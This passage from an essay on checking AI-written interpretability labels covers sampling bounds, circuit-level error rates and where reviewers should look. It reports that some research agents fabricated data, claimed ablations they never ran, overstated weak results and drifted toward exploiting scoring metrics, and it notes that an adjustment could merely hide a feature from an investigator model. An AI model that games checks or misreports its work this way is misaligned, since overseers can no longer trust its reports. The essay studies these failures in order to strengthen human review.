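- The second was "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", continued with "Animated". The graph had separate groups for competing award categories, such as animation and documentary, which suggests that the model was preparing several answers at once.

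Finding two interesting graphs in ten is a good use of reading time if such graphs are rare. But nobody knows how rare they are, because nobody read a sample of the other 990. Even if someone had read 30 of those at random and found nothing, up to about 90 of the 990 could still be interesting (at 95% confidence), so the judge might have missed nearly all the interesting graphs.

The judge also worked only from text. To score well for an unexpected mechanism, a graph needs groups that a person wouldn't have guessed from the prompt, and a mislabelled group can easily look like that. A search for surprises will therefore tend to turn up labelling errors along with discoveries. In the river graph, the river features could help to produce "Fork" without any plan for the words after it, because "North Fork" is often part of a river's name.

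Patel and colleagues present the search as a proof of concept and use circuit tracing to generate hypotheses. For that purpose, a few false leads among ten graphs do little harm, as long as someone tests a lead before relying on it.

### The case for dropping item-by-item review

People can't read everything these systems produce. At one minute per label, checking the 307,200 neuron labels from OpenAI's 2023 project would take 5,120 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. GPT-2 XL, the model in that project, is tiny by current standards.

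Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (Bissell, Byun and Balsam, 2025) draws on several months of using agents for interpretability research and calls human verification the main bottleneck. It describes the growing backlog of unchecked work as "validation debt", but argues that this debt is less harmful in research than in software. People struggle to change an agent-built application that nobody understands without more help from agents, but they can work on a question even if a related experiment hasn't been checked. By the same reasoning, unchecked labels do no harm until somebody relies on them.

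Human labels aren't a perfect standard either, as the errors in published circuits show. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels from three sources for 27 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Expert interpretability researchers, who could test their own prompts and steer the model, wrote labels with an average detection score of 58.0%. An agent with similar tools scored 80.9%, and Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot labelling library, scored 85.1%. If detection scores are a good measure of label quality, the experts' labels were worse than both automated sets.

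Finally, a machine can run the decisive tests. Chenhao Tan, a MechEvalAgent researcher, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an agent can check many claims by ablation. For example, a program could run ADAG's ablations on the Dallas prompt and compare the results with the labels without human input.

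### The case for keeping it

The human experts' low scores also support the opposite conclusion, that human reviewers are still needed. For one feature, the human label covered "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and "to" in "to date". It scored 59%, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the human labels were more accurate because they covered weaker activations and exceptions, which made them harder for the scoring model to apply. However, they wrote the quality criteria themselves, and being hard to apply is a real fault in a label. They also found that a simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the highest-scoring result. They think every approach they tried drifted towards exploiting the score. If nobody had compared the labels with the features, the higher scores would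 have looked like progress.

Automatic interventions can fail in a similar way, because an intervention can run without error and still not test the intended claim. A second model may not detect this problem if it shares the first one's errors. A model that writes or judges labels could also deliberately mislead people, and its approval would then be worthless as evidence. The summary of Tan's talk describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they hadn't. Tan thinks automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, but that they don't yet have the tools to check the automated evaluators.

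Goodfire attributes much of the difficulty to research having no equivalent of a software test suite, which an agent can run to check whether it has finished and whether the result is right. Its agents tended to be too optimistic. Some made up data when a bug blocked the real experiment, described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or accepted 100% accuracy that came from an error. Goodfire uses other models as critics, which catch some of these mistakes, and it expects many of the mistakes to disappear as models improve.

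Some evidence suggests that this has started to happen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked authors from each paper to review the results. One question was about controlling a language model's personas, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of API credit for each. The researchers found no significant attempts to game the evaluation. The main agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and caught all five cases in which a helper agent had made up or misreported a result.

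The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but they abandoned promising ideas after small tests on poorly chosen data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the human reviewer called "proof by example".

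An AI reviewer had made the same objection. The AI reviews generally contained many of the human experts' main criticisms, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate it was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

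Two projects are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but newer models may do better. Labelling a component is also a much narrower task than writing a paper, but an agent such as HYVE still has to decide after every experiment whether the evidence is strong enough to reject its hypothesis, and the agents in the two projects got this kind of decision wrong.

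Khan and colleagues conclude that, for now, agents are most useful as assistants to human researchers. They want even plausible explanations to pass a causal test before anyone accepts them, and failed and incomplete experiments to stay visible to people.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda Barez published at Oxford University in January 2026, gives people a larger role. Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that a model is wrong. Suppose a medical model advises against surgery, and a component involved in the decision could detect either old age or high risk. An agent would test the component on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few, then explain the result in medical terms. Barez would compare how many known errors doctors catch with this explanation, with no explanation, and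 with the model's own account. He would also count how often the agent's explanation leads doctors to reject correct advice.

The agenda reports no results, but one of its examples shows why an outside check matters. A doctor asks the system to stop a patient's hair colour from influencing advice about surgery. The system adjusts the medical model until an "investigator" model, trained to read the medical model's activations, answers "No" when asked whether hair colour matters. It then asks the investigator again to confirm that the change worked, so an adjustment that only hid the influence from the investigator would pass. The doctor could test the change independently by entering the same patient with different hair colours and seeing whether the advice differs.

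People can't review every label because there are too many, but by reviewing a small number they can measure how often a system is wrong and catch some of its most harmful mistakes.

### How many labels to check

Reviewers first have to agree on what counts as an error. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder and rejected 19 (38%). Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described a feature's inputs when they should have described its effect on the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. If they had counted only factual mistakes, the error rate would have been 4%. For circuit work, the seven labels that missed an effect on the output are probably among the most serious errors, because they misdescribe the component's role.

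The next step is to check a random sample. If a share p of all labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean check:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate across all the labels is below about 5%, however many there are.

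| Labels checked | Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

These limits assume that the reviewer notices every error. To test this, a colleague can secretly mix in some labels that belong to other components. If the reviewer catches 80% of these, the limit after finding no errors in 60 labels rises from 4.9% to about 6.1% (4.9/0.8). Reviewers are more likely to catch a bad label if they use it to predict the result of an experiment before they see the result.

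A team also can't keep drawing samples until one comes out clean. If 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance of having no errors. With ten separate samples, the chance that at least one is clean is 38%. This could easily happen to a team that changes its prompts slightly after each failed check without improving the labels. The team should report every sample it drew.

The result applies only to the kind of labels that the reviewer sampled. Finding no errors in the labels for capitals would not have revealed the uninformative groups that Patel and colleagues' pipeline produced for addition. Reviewers therefore need a new sample for each new type of task, explainer or model.

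### From single labels to whole circuits

A low error rate per label can still leave most circuits with a mistake. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HYVE gave 79% of components the right tag. If each of ten labels in a circuit has a 79% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is

0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

| Chance that each label is right | All 3 right | All 10 right |
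| --- | --- | --- |
| 79% | 49% | 9% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

If reviewers check 60 labels and find no mistakes, that supports an accuracy of roughly 95%. At that accuracy, 40% of ten-part circuits would still have at least one wrong label. Supporting the 99% row would take a check of about 300 labels with no mistakes.

Errors in a real circuit probably aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands the task may mislabel several components at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer circuits and leaves more circuits fully correct. If the labels in each circuit were always all right or all wrong, 79% of circuits would be fully correct. A reviewer can estimate the actual share of fully correct circuits by sampling whole circuits instead of single labels.

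A conclusion may also depend on only a few of the labels. If it depends on three of the ten, the chance that all three are right is 49%, compared with 9% for all ten, and checking only those three takes less than a third of the work.

### Where to look first

Beyond the random sample, reviewers should spend their time where errors are likely or serious. Unresolved hypotheses are the easiest cases to find, since a program can pick them out of HYVE's log. The reviewer should receive the whole record along with the final description, because a test that crashed needs better code, whereas three refuted hypotheses may call for a new idea.

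Reviewers should next check the labels on which the judges disagree. Taking the lower of two scores is sensible for grading a benchmark, but it hides disagreement, because a 2 and a 0 produce the same result as two zeros. A system that keeps both scores can send labels whose scores differ to a person.

High-stakes claims need review even when they pass every judge. If someone plans to switch off a cluster to make a model safer, a person should check the cluster's label and read some of the model's answers with the cluster off. The size of a cluster's effect is a better guide here than its label's wording, as with ADAG's "ridiculous-to-introductory" cluster.

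Model critics can help with all three groups, but a long list of objections isn't much use to a busy reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues found that the serious criticisms were present but got no more weight than the trivial ones. A critic could instead mark which objections would overturn the conclusion if correct, and list those first.

Directed review can't replace the random sample. Suppose a system writes 1,000 labels and flags 200 of them for one of these reasons.

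| | Labels | Wrong | Checked by people | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 200 | 60 | All 200 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 80 | 60 at random | About 6 |

A flagged label is three times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but a team that checked only the flagged labels would correct 60 errors and have no evidence of the other 80. Those 80 include any errors that all the judges share, because shared errors cause no disagreement.

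At ten minutes per label, the 260 checks take about 43 hours, compared with 167 for all 1,000. If reviewers find six errors in the random sample, the error rate among the unflagged labels is probably between about 5% and 20%. The team can also use the six errors to decide what to fix. If four of the wrong labels describe a feature's inputs but miss its effect on the output, giving the explainer a list of the tokens each feature promotes might correct many of the remaining errors. The team would then need to check a new random sample to see whether it did.
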